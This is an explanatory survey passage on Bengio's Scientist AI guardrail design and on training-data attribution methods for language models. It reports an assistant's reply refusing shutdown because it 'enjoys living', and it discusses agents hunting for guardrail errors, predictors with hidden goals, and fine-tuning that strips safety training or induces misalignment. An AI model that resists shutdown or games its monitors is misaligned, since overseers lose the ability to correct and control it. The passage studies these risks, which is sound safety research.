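In 2024, Bengio returned to this problem in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, which proposed that a system should reject an action if any plausible theory predicts it would cause major harm. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, an action that passes this check is safe.

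Suppose a system has two theories about a proposed action. Theory A has a posterior probability of 0.9 and gives a 0.001 chance of harm. Theory B has a posterior of 0.1 and gives a 0.5 chance. Averaging over the theories gives

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.0509$$

The cautious estimate is the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives, which is 0.5. If the designers block any action with more than a 10% chance of harm, they would allow this one based on the average but block it based on the cautious estimate. The average is a sensible guide over many such actions, but if theory B is true, it understates the danger of this one about tenfold. The cautious estimate is at least as high as the real risk whichever theory is true.

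How much this rule restricts the system depends on which theories count as plausible. If the system takes seriously a one-in-a-million theory that every action leads to disaster, it will never do anything. Bengio's formula for the search therefore multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm it predicts and compares the result with a threshold. For theory B the product is 0.05, so the designers would have to set the threshold below 0.05 to block the action.

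Later that year Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They derived upper limits on the probability of harm under the true but unknown theory by searching for cautious theories that were still plausible. They did this both for independent observations and for data that depend on earlier observations. They tested the resulting guardrails on a simulated slot machine that could explode, a much simpler setting than a language model.

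### One predictor, trained to explain

In February 2025 Bengio, Cohen and colleagues published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposed a Scientist AI. The system would combine a world model that generates theories with an inference machine that answers questions, and both would represent uncertainty explicitly. That June Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

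LawZero released a fuller design in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts a single network, the Predictor, at the centre. It takes a statement y and a context x, both in ordinary language, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. Its training objective reaches zero only when every answer matches the exact posterior. So the part that Bengio considered safest in 2026 answers questions, which in 2023 was the job of the network he called the AI Agent.

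The training data are roughly the same texts that other developers use, but software first marks most statements as communication acts, such as "this website stated in 2025 that X". It marks a much smaller group as plain facts, such as theorems with computer-checked proofs, program outputs, and direct measurements. According to Bengio, engineers only have to decide how to treat each source, not each sentence.

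An ordinary language model learns to continue a text the way its author would, while the Predictor has to explain why the text exists. Suppose fifty websites claim that a pill cures colds. A model that imitates the websites would recommend the pill. The Predictor starts with a prior probability that the pill works, say 1%, and updates it on the evidence. Suppose the chance of seeing fifty such claims is 60% if the pill works and 50% if it doesn't, since the makers would advertise it either way. With these invented numbers, the claims raise the probability only to 1.2%. If a trial then records a result that is 16 times as likely when the pill works, the probability rises to about 16%.

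Bengio and colleagues pair the Predictor with an Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that might account for the data. Whenever the data contain "someone wrote X", the Explainer must include "X is true" among the candidates, and the Predictor must give it a probability. This rule gives the Predictor practice in subjects such as psychology and politics, where few facts come with a proof. For a hard question, the Explainer can also suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over several sets of these statements. Bengio and colleagues describe this process as system 2 and a direct answer as system 1.

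### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor could still become dangerous if its developers rewarded it for being right in future. Bengio once showed reinforcement-learning researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil." He told 80,000 Hours that a predictor rewarded for future accuracy might lie to get more computing power, or might prefer a world without people because it would be easier to predict.

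Scientist AI therefore trains on a fixed set of past data. Developers may not choose between versions of the Predictor based on the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Developers can still train the Predictor to forecast the effects of an action, including those of publishing its own forecast.

They also define the idea formally. For example, a counter might move around a ring of numbered positions, with each forecast nudging it left or right. A random draw decides where the numbering begins, so rotating the numbers does not change the prior. A predictor that steers the counter to position 7 then has a counterpart that steers it to position 2. Consequence-invariant training must treat the two alike, so it cannot favour position 7.

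This symmetry argument doesn't protect against some targets. If left and right on a line are mirror images, the middle is its own mirror image, so a predictor that always steers towards the middle passes the test. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection depends on how many such swaps exist for a given event, which they do not analyse. For an event like humans losing control of AI, it isn't obvious what an equally likely counterpart would be, so the formal definition may add little to the ban on rewarding consequences.

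The Predictor doesn't decide what to release. Separate code, the scaffold, asks it how likely some harmful event H is if the system gives a particular answer and how likely H is if the system gives none. The guardrail then compares the two on a log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{answer}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{no answer})$$

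If Δ reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. In the earlier example, the Predictor's own estimate would be the average, 0.0509. If withholding the answer leaves a 0.1% risk, releasing it multiplies the odds of harm by about 54, and Δ is about 4. If the risk is already 3% without the answer, releasing it multiplies the odds by only 1.7, and Δ is about 0.55. The 2026 guardrail therefore measures the added risk and no longer looks for the most alarming plausible theory. This is easier to compute, but it loses the guarantee that the estimate is high enough whichever theory is true. It also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which would not be true for an emergency service.

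Some forecasts cause the outcomes they predict. If a trusted system announced that a bank would probably fail, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the failure, though a forecast that the bank would survive would have been just as accurate. When more than one forecast would prove accurate, the scaffold has to choose between them by rules that people can inspect, such as picking the one with less predicted harm.

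### How unlikely a dangerous predictor is

Training might still produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident. In a talk, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, used the game of Go to explain why he thinks this is very unlikely. Suppose only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, and a player must find a good one 100 times. Someone choosing at random succeeds with probability

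$$0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$$

Bengio treats the logarithm of this number as a measure of agency, because it is the amount of information (here about 664 bits) needed to pick out a winning strategy. He argues that misleading people into handing over power is similar, because a predictor would need to get many answers wrong in a coordinated way, and very few possible predictors do that.

But programs play Go extremely well because developers reward them for winning. Training also finds accurate predictors, which are extremely rare among networks with random settings. The Go figure is reassuring only if training doesn't push towards dangerous predictors, and the argument for consequence invariance is that it removes that push.

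The theorem in the 2026 paper makes this dependence explicit. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit that the designers choose. Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

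$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

Suppose 70% of trained predictors fall in a band where one in a billion was dangerous at the start, and 30% in a band where four in a billion were. If C is 100, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most 0.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup> + 0.3 × 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, or about two in ten million. The simpler formula gives an upper bound of four in ten million. If C were a billion, the theorem would guarantee nothing, because the bound would exceed 1.

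The proof takes a few lines if C is assumed to be limited, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The main dispute is whether C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly. They expect C to be small because nothing in training points to the dangerous predictors, so any concentration on them would have to be accidental. This is plausible but may be too optimistic in one respect. A predictor needs a good internal model of lying and scheming to forecast liars and schemers well, so making it more accurate could also supply some of what a dangerous predictor needs. Bengio and colleagues reply that modelling an agent is different from being one.

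For R, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users through 100 risky exchanges each, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error has a 1% chance and all are independent, the probability is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the probability could be far higher. A single mistaken belief, for example that users who joke about suicide are never at risk, could cause thousands of errors at once, and the probability of all the errors could then be close to the probability that the guardrail holds that belief. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous and argue that it must be rare among predictors with similar loss, but they have not shown this for any particular harm.

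The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior, not by what would happen. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will miss it. The designers must also show that the risks from many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable one.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The guardrail is useful only if the Predictor's answer about harm reflects what it has learned about harm. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why this is difficult when they set out the ELK problem. In their example, a system predicts what the security cameras around a diamond will show. Its owners train a reporter to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", using cases that people can check. One kind of reporter reports what the system has learned, while another predicts what a person watching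 the cameras would believe. Both give the same answers in every training case and differ only when a thief fakes the camera feed.

Bengio's answer relies on the two kinds of statement. The question can be put as "someone would say the diamond is there", which is about people, or as "the diamond is there", which is about the world. The unobserved causes in his system have names in English, so he expects the Predictor to understand new ones as a language model understands new sentences. In the 2025 talk he claimed only a partial solution. He argued that with enough data and computing power, a confident "true" or "false" would be reliable, but the system might answer "unknown" about something it could work out. That is acceptable for a guardrail, which can block whatever the system is unsure about.

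This reply moves the difficulty to the meaning of "true". Engineers mark as facts only statements that people have verified, so "true" and "a careful person would accept it" fit the marked data equally well, as do the two reporters. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the ordinary meaning because facts about the world explain a wider range of texts than people's opinions do. When an audience member asked which part of the programme would be hardest, Bengio answered that the meaning of the unobserved statements might drift. He had arguments against this but could not rule it out. The 2026 paper adds that a network may hold beliefs that it cannot put into words.

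"Harm" raises the same difficulty. Other researchers seeking guarantees usually need a formula that separates harmful outcomes from harmless ones, and Bengio thinks nobody can write one for human affairs. He would describe H in ordinary language and have the Predictor average over its possible meanings. Suppose one reading has a probability of 0.7 and gives a 1% risk, and another has a probability of 0.3 and gives a 60% risk. The average risk is about 19%, which would exceed most guardrails' thresholds. This works when the Predictor includes the worrying reading in its average. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve alignment by itself. They can use a weaker definition because they don't train anything to get around it.

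A network still has to do the computation, and in 2024 Bengio identified missing theories as the most dangerous kind of error. If the network has never found theory B, it will estimate a 0.1% risk in the earlier example and approve the action. Drawing more samples from the same network won't reveal the gap, because the network almost never samples theories to which it gives almost no probability. He suggested also sampling from a more exploratory network and giving the system every theory that people have written down, so that it would miss only theories that people had missed too.

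The 2026 paper relies on large safety margins and on refusing to answer when errors could be large. Its accuracy claims hold in the limit of infinite data and computing, and it leaves to later work how large the errors would be with realistic amounts of either. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement released with the paper, claimed that there was no trade-off between accuracy and safety. There could still be a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because a system that refuses whenever it is unsure may refuse often.

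### From predictor to agent

Anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it how likely each available action is to achieve a goal and choosing the action with the highest probability. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, recalled this as an early criticism of the plan. Bengio's 2023 post had already described this as a possible use of the predictor.

By 2026 Bengio had stopped treating agency as something to avoid, because companies and their customers want agents. He now plans to build an agent from the same network by asking the network both which action would achieve the user's goal and which would cause harm. But an agent may search for the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000 and an agent tries 50,000 harmful plans, about five should pass. Bengio agreed that no guardrail can withstand an opponent that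 trains specifically to defeat it. However, he said that if the same developers train both the agent and the guardrail, they can stop the agent from optimising in areas where the guardrail is uncertain.

Bengio told the interviewer that the mathematics behind the predictor would extend to this agent. The 2026 paper doesn't include that extension and excludes agents from its guarantee. It also excludes deliberate misuse, and he acknowledged that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than a loss of control.

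Extending the programme to agents means its guarantee must hold even under a deliberate search for errors, which a guarantee for a forecaster need not do. But a guarantee for agents would be far more useful to companies. An AI that only proposes theories would have been safer, though it would have made little difference without a worldwide ban on agents.

The other serious objection is time. Wiblin asked whether anyone would adopt the method, even if it works, before companies had built dangerous systems in the usual way. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on conventional models, while Bengio said LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for more. The guarantees require training from scratch, which would cost billions of dollars at full scale.

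Bengio's answer is to produce something useful at each stage. LawZero will first build a guardrail to monitor other companies' agents, probably by fine-tuning an existing model, which gives up the mathematical guarantee. The agent will come later, and he expects it to take years. He argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying a different approach, and that companies would find it hard to trust a monitor that might itself be deceptive.

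Wiblin's reply was about priorities. If crude fixes to existing models could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would remove 40 percentage points of risk, and a perfect solution could remove at most 10 more. Bengio said the two efforts don't exclude each other, and at LawZero's present size they hardly compete. The calculation would change if a leading company moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI.

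### What LawZero has proved and tested

In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed three papers, none of which reports training the Predictor. The only experimental one showed that existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers add noise to their internal activity or switch part of it off. Because developers sometimes do the same during training, the finding suggests a model might be able to tell when it is in training. That matters for conventional models, but it doesn't show whether Scientist AI works.

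| Claim | Support by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior has no preference between futures that the prior cannot distinguish | Proved from the definitions |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C is limited |
| C and R are both small | Argued from geometry, with no measurement |
| "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning outside mathematics and science | Assumed, with proposed tests |
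| Fine-tuning on marked data makes a model more honest | Planned experiment |
| An agent built from the Predictor keeps the guarantee | Claimed in an interview, outside the 2026 paper |

Some experiments have begun. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most open models his team had tried scored worse on standard tests after even a little fine-tuning, which makes it hard to show that his method preserves ability. He suspected that developers had trained the models too closely on those tests. He plans to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. He also plans to measure deception in a larger model as fine-tuning continues.

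Bengio and colleagues also describe how to look for evidence against their claim. Other researchers could train many predictors and search those with similar loss for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would prove little, because a search can easily miss predictors that rare. Nobody has been able to begin this search because there is no working Predictor.

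### What survived from the older programme

The main idea that Scientist AI keeps from Bengio's earlier work is approximating a Bayesian posterior with a neural network. It also keeps causal modelling but uses it differently. The Predictor treats the release of each answer as an intervention, so that it can forecast the effects without being rewarded for them. The distinction between system 1 and system 2 became the distinction between the Predictor and the Explainer. Bengio still expects causal understanding to help a guardrail handle unfamiliar questions, a long-standing interest of his that safety also depends on.

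Generative flow networks have almost disappeared from the 2026 paper. It cites the 2022 work on causal graphs as an early implementation, but its safety argument doesn't rely on flow networks, and developers may use any training objective whose minimum is the posterior. Bengio also dropped the search for the worst plausible theory and the separate generator of theories. He added the marking of claims, the ban on rewarding consequences and the argument about rare predictors, all of which address hidden goals. These changes suggest that he wasn't protecting his favourite technique.

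The method suits the safety problem well when the system is a guardrail, which needs an honest probability that an action will cause harm. It suits an agent less well, because an agent will also look for errors in that probability. Exact inference is impossible, but much of the safety argument can survive without it because the argument concerns which predictions training selects. The argument fails if training greatly increases the share of dangerous predictions. As with assistance games, the truth has to be among the possibilities that the system considers, though language and code can express many more possibilities than a list of reward functions contains.

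Complete success would let developers monitor their agents with a system they had reason to trust, or replace their training method altogether. Partial success would be harder to act on, because the theorem would not cover a fine-tuned guardrail, which would have to compete with ordinary monitors on test results.

It is less clear that Bengio would have chosen a Bayesian design if he had started from the safety problem alone. His main protection against hidden goals is consequence invariance, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that some non-Bayesian predictors would probably have this property. Even a predictor that gives the same answer to every question has it. The posterior is meant to make the answers accurate and suitably uncertain, which is a good reason to want it, but other kinds of predictor might do that well enough with fewer resources, and nobody has yet compared them.

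## From influence functions to training-data attribution

Bengio wants to shape what a model learns by marking its data before training, while researchers in training-data attribution start from something a trained model did and estimate which training examples caused it. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, whom Arb Research also lists among Anthropic's safety researchers, brought two older methods to this problem. In 2023, he and his colleagues studied large language models by combining influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, with his own technique for speeding up neural network training. Other researchers have since tested how reliable the results are.

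### How one observation shifts an estimate

A single odd measurement can shift an average or tilt a line fitted to a set of points. The statisticians Frank Hampel, in 1974, and Dennis Cook, in 1979, developed ways to detect this. According to *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024), they aimed to measure how sensitive an estimate is to individual data points.

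The obvious way to find out how much one observation matters is to delete it and calculate again. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4. Without the 10 the mean is 2, so removing it changes the mean by −2. Recalculating a mean costs nothing, but nobody can retrain a large language model once for every text in its training data. An influence function estimates the change from the finished model alone:

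$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^*)$$

Here θ* is the trained parameters, z is one training example and f is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability the model assigns to a certain answer. The formula is easiest to read from right to left, starting with the gradient of the example's loss, which shows how hard the example pushes on each parameter and in which direction.

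H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Its inverse converts a push on the parameters into a movement. The movement is larger in directions where the loss curves less, because moving that way raises the loss on the rest of the data less. For example, the same push moves the parameters a hundred times further in a direction with curvature 1 than in one with curvature 100. The first gradient then gives the effect of that movement on f.

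An example's influence is a rate of change per unit of weight on that example. In a training set of N examples, each has a weight of 1/N in the average loss, so the estimated effect of removing one is −1/N times its influence.

The mean of the four numbers is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − z)². At θ = 4, the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, and because the quantity of interest is θ itself, its gradient is also 1. The influence is therefore 6, and the estimated effect of removing the 10 is 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5, while the true effect is −2.

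The estimate is too small because it extends the initial slope in a straight line. As the 10 loses weight, the other three numbers make up more of the total, and each further reduction in its weight moves the mean more. The slope is 6 at the start and about 10.7 once the 10 is gone. With more data, the error almost disappears. In a set of 1,000 numbers, removing one that lies 6 above the mean changes the mean by −0.006006, and the influence function predicts −0.006.

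### What the formula estimates in a neural network

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the method into machine learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They used it to explain a network's predictions and to find mislabelled training examples. The computation needed to invert a Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so they approximated the product of the inverse Hessian and a vector using many steps that each take less computation.

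The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is usually true of a neural network, because many settings of its parameters are equally good and engineers usually stop training early. Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi tested how this affects influence estimates in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks, often wrong for deep ones such as the image classifier ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Their accuracy also depended on the network's width, its training settings and the choice of test image.

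Grosse helped explain why in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), which divides the gap between the estimate and true retraining into five parts. First, retraining from scratch can end at a different good solution, while the formula describes a small shift from the present one. Second, the damping term that engineers add so that they can invert the Hessian keeps the parameters close to where they were. Third, if training stopped early, retraining also changes the network by training it for longer. The last two parts are the straight-line error from the example of the mean and the error in approximating the inverse. In most networks these two were at least ten times smaller than the rest.

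Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula was accurately estimating a different quantity than intended, which they called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute the PBRF, a researcher starts from the trained network and raises its loss on the chosen example, while penalising any change in its other predictions or its parameters. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, from a set of images of handwritten digits and measured the correlation between the estimates and each possible target, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

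| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues argued that the PBRF is good enough for most of the original purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. That is fair, because finding bad labels requires a ranking, not an exact forecast. A developer who deletes data because a model behaves badly needs more than a ranking, since she will retrain and wants to know how the new model will behave. But exact forecasts for one deleted example would not help her much, because they depend heavily on chance differences between training runs. She would usually delete thousands of examples at once, and Bae and colleagues found that the estimates became less accurate as more examples were removed.

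*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and questioned the measures researchers had used to check the estimates.

### Grosse's approximation of curvature

Even with the PBRF as the target, computing influence still requires accounting for the curvature. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the full curvature matrix would have about 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> entries, far more than any computer can store.

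In 2015, James Martens and Grosse had published a way to compress such tables, called Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). They wanted to train networks faster by using the curvature of the loss to choose better steps. K-FAC treats each layer separately. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of an input signal and an error signal at the output. K-FAC assumes these two signals are statistically independent, so one small table for the inputs and another for the error signals can replace the layer's large one.

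A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table would have a trillion entries. The two small tables have a million entries each, and a computer can invert them in seconds. Other researchers later added a correction to K-FAC to make EK-FAC, which keeps the directions K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each of them directly.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC to Anthropic models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The older approach needed up to thousands of new steps for each question about the model. With EK-FAC, the researchers fit the curvature once and reuse it for every question. They also had to compare each question with a huge number of training texts, so they handled dozens of questions in a single pass through the data.

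They checked EK-FAC against the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. It agreed with the PBRF about as well as the older approach did, and both did better than a calculation that ignored curvature. They didn't retrain the language model without particular texts, because that would have taken too much compute. Their test therefore shows that EK-FAC approximates the PBRF well but, as they acknowledged, not that the PBRF captures what training does.

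K-FAC predates the safety question, but Grosse and colleagues give safety as the reason for their work. They wanted to know whether a model that asks people not to shut it down is repeating passages from its training data or combining what it knows in more creative ways.

### What the Anthropic study found

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most questions they scanned at least 10 million training passages of 512 tokens each. Several questions used replies an early Anthropic assistant had given in conversation. In one, a user says an experiment is over and asks the assistant to agree to be shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning.

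The most influential passages depended heavily on the size of the model.

| Reply under study | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Influential text, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to be shut down | Passages on Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics that shared words such as "existing" and "continue" | A science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer called Hal wants its crew to stay |
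| Planning to make a huge number of paperclips | The word "paper" repeated hundreds of times | A discussion of an AI that might hide its abilities to protect itself |
| Wanting to become superintelligent | Advice about Minecraft servers that mentioned gathering resources and defending yourself | An article arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its off switch |

The larger model had learned from texts with a similar theme, even when they shared few words with the reply. One of the top passages for the shutdown reply described a man dying of thirst in a desert. The coffee article makes the argument that Russell used to motivate his off-switch research. For the paperclip and superintelligence replies, nearly all the top passages for the largest model were articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI, so these warnings had helped the model write in the role of a dangerous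 AI.

Grosse and colleagues took this as support for imitation. If the refusal had come from planning, they would have expected to find passages involving complex plans, and they found none. They called this weak evidence, because a general ability to plan might come from a great many texts, none of which would stand out. A more important limitation for safety is that the experiment covered only pretraining and used smaller models than the one behind the assistant. It can therefore help explain how the assistant became able to give such a reply, but not why later training didn't prevent it.

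The study also found that influence depends on word order. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", which the model should complete with "George Washington", passages that give the description before the name have a strong influence, but those that give the name first have almost none. In a test on translation from English to Chinese, a passage with each English sentence before its Chinese version had an influence of 0.116. Reversing the order reduced this to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone.

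Grosse and colleagues suggest that a network handles words it has already read mainly in its lower layers and words it is about to produce mainly in its upper layers, so learning in one set of layers does not carry over to the other. They also warn that the finding concerns influence functions, which describe small changes around the final parameters. A model might learn to connect the two orders through larger changes earlier in training.

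No single passage mattered much. An influence of 1 means that one extra copy of a passage would make the reply about 2.7 times as likely. Grosse and colleagues plotted the scores for eight replies on the largest model, and no passage reached 1. Few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to an increase of about 11%. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. So a developer who wanted to prevent the shutdown reply would have to remove or rewrite a whole class of texts. The scores suggest which class, but nobody has retrained those models to test this.

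### Scores against known causes

Researchers who already know the cause of a behaviour can check whether influence functions find it. For such a test, described in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. This undid its safety training, raising the share of harmful requests it complied with from 0.24% to about 90%. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the share at 0.48%, so the 20 harmful examples were responsible for the rise.

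They then asked which examples had caused the harmful answers. Three ways of computing influence picked a harmful example as the most influential in 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of cases. Picking at random would have done so 8% of the time. For an answer about insider trading, one method picked an example about recycling paper and the other two picked an explanation of linear regression.

Li and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which compared the model's internal activity on the harmful answer with its activity on each training example and picked the closest match. It was right 97.7% of the time. The influence methods scored between 92.5% and 95% when half the training examples were harmful, so they failed mainly when the cause was rare, which is when a developer would most need help.

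"Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?" attributes the method's weak results to poor approximations of the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence itself, because a large change in parameters need not change behaviour much. The paper didn't test EK-FAC, and its formula doesn't correct for examples with unusually large gradients. Later researchers often make that correction, which may explain their better results.

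Tests on facts have also favoured simple methods. BM25, a standard search formula, scores a document by the words it shares with a query, without using the model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier studies in which BM25 beat attribution methods at finding the training texts that contain a fact. In a third, which used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, the texts that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time.

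A text that states a fact isn't always the text that taught it to the model. Models can sometimes recall a fact when the two names in it never appear together in training, perhaps from learning related facts. Attribution is supposed to find the texts that caused the model's output, so a test that counts only relevant texts can favour a search engine, which is designed to find them, even when the attribution scores are right.

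Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test that avoids this problem. They removed every sentence with a certain property from a training set, then trained one model on the full data and another on the reduced data. They kept only test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. One property was the use of reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself". Other properties included facts such as the capital of Poland. The models were of the older GPT-2 type, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

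They then compared K-FAC, two other attribution methods and BM25. For each test case, they also subtracted a sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one, which should cancel out whatever the two versions share. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but many lacked the property that the researchers had removed, and the results varied with the type of property, the size of the model and the method. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, earlier researchers who studied attribution in pretraining had assumed that the methods worked as intended.

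The choice of method therefore matters. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that covers choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased text and tracing facts, found that no method was best at every task and that some simple alternatives did well enough. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that traces the output to the data they wanted to blame. A company in a dispute over copyright or the source of a harmful answer would have a reason to do this.

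### Better forecasts of retraining

Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom returned to the original problem of predicting what happens when data are left out. In *MAGIC* (2025), they calculate how the result would respond to a small change in the weight of each training example by tracing its effect back through every step of the training run, rather than taking the shortcut of looking only at the finished model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single calculation of this kind is enough to forecast the effect of removing any subset of the data.

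To test MAGIC, the researchers dropped a random part of the training data, retrained the model and compared the result with MAGIC's forecast. When they dropped 1% of the data, the forecasts correlated almost perfectly with the real outcomes, while the correlation for older methods stayed below 0.4. The forecasts were worse when they dropped 20%, because MAGIC still extends a straight line from the current slope. It would make the same error with the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, predicting that dropping the 10 changes the mean by −1.5 when the true change is −2.

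MAGIC removes most of the errors that Bae and colleagues identified, because it follows the actual training run and does not require the loss to have a single lowest point. It takes a lot of compute, since each behaviour studied needs its own pass back through training, and Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their comparison for this reason. Its tests also dropped examples at random, whereas a developer would drop those with the highest scores. Dropping those changes the model more than dropping the same number at random, so it is a harder test of the linear approximation.

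Developers could save a lot of computation if influence scores from a small model applied to a large one. Alaa Khaddaj, Logan Engstrom and Aleksander Madry argued in a 2025 paper, which Arb Research lists among OpenAI's outputs, that training data affects small and large models in similar ways. Grosse and colleagues' table is evidence against this, at least for the top passages, because those for the smallest model shared words with the query, while those for the largest shared its themes.

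### Finding the data behind a bad trait

In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. It is a good case for training-data attribution because the examples that cause the behaviour may look nothing like it.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) investigated which training examples cause misalignment. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and another model judged about 45% of the answers to be misaligned. To estimate influence, they used the difference between its misaligned and aligned answers, so that the scores would reflect misalignment and not just the habit of giving advice.

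They then removed a fifth of the examples, about 1,180, and trained again. For each choice of what to remove, they trained 12 models with different random settings, because results can vary by chance from run to run.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
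| The fifth that a text classifier rated most harmful | about 45% |
| The fifth that the classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

The classifier was WildGuard, which judges whether a text is harmful without looking at the model under study. It changed the result much less than the influence scores did, so the scores contained information about the model that the texts alone did not. Paulo and colleagues also sorted the examples into ten groups by influence and trained on each group separately. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the top group raised the rate of misaligned answers by about 20 percentage points, and training on the bottom group lowered it by about the same amount.

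This remedy is weak, since the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. A developer who knew that all 5,900 examples were bad advice would delete them. When Paulo and colleagues mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with EK-FAC did. In that more realistic case, a developer could have used a classifier instead of attribution.

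EK-FAC's curvature correction also added little. A plain comparison of gradients gave almost as good results and ran much faster, so Paulo and colleagues used it for most of their other models. The scores worked best on the model that produced them. Scores from other model families also helped, but less, so developers would have to recompute them for each model to get the full benefit.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single answer in the formula with a trait. A trait such as "evil" often corresponds to a direction in a language model's internal activity, and the method estimates how much each training example strengthens activity in that direction. Someone looking for the source of flattery, for example, doesn't have to pick one flattering answer and risk getting back texts that share its wording.

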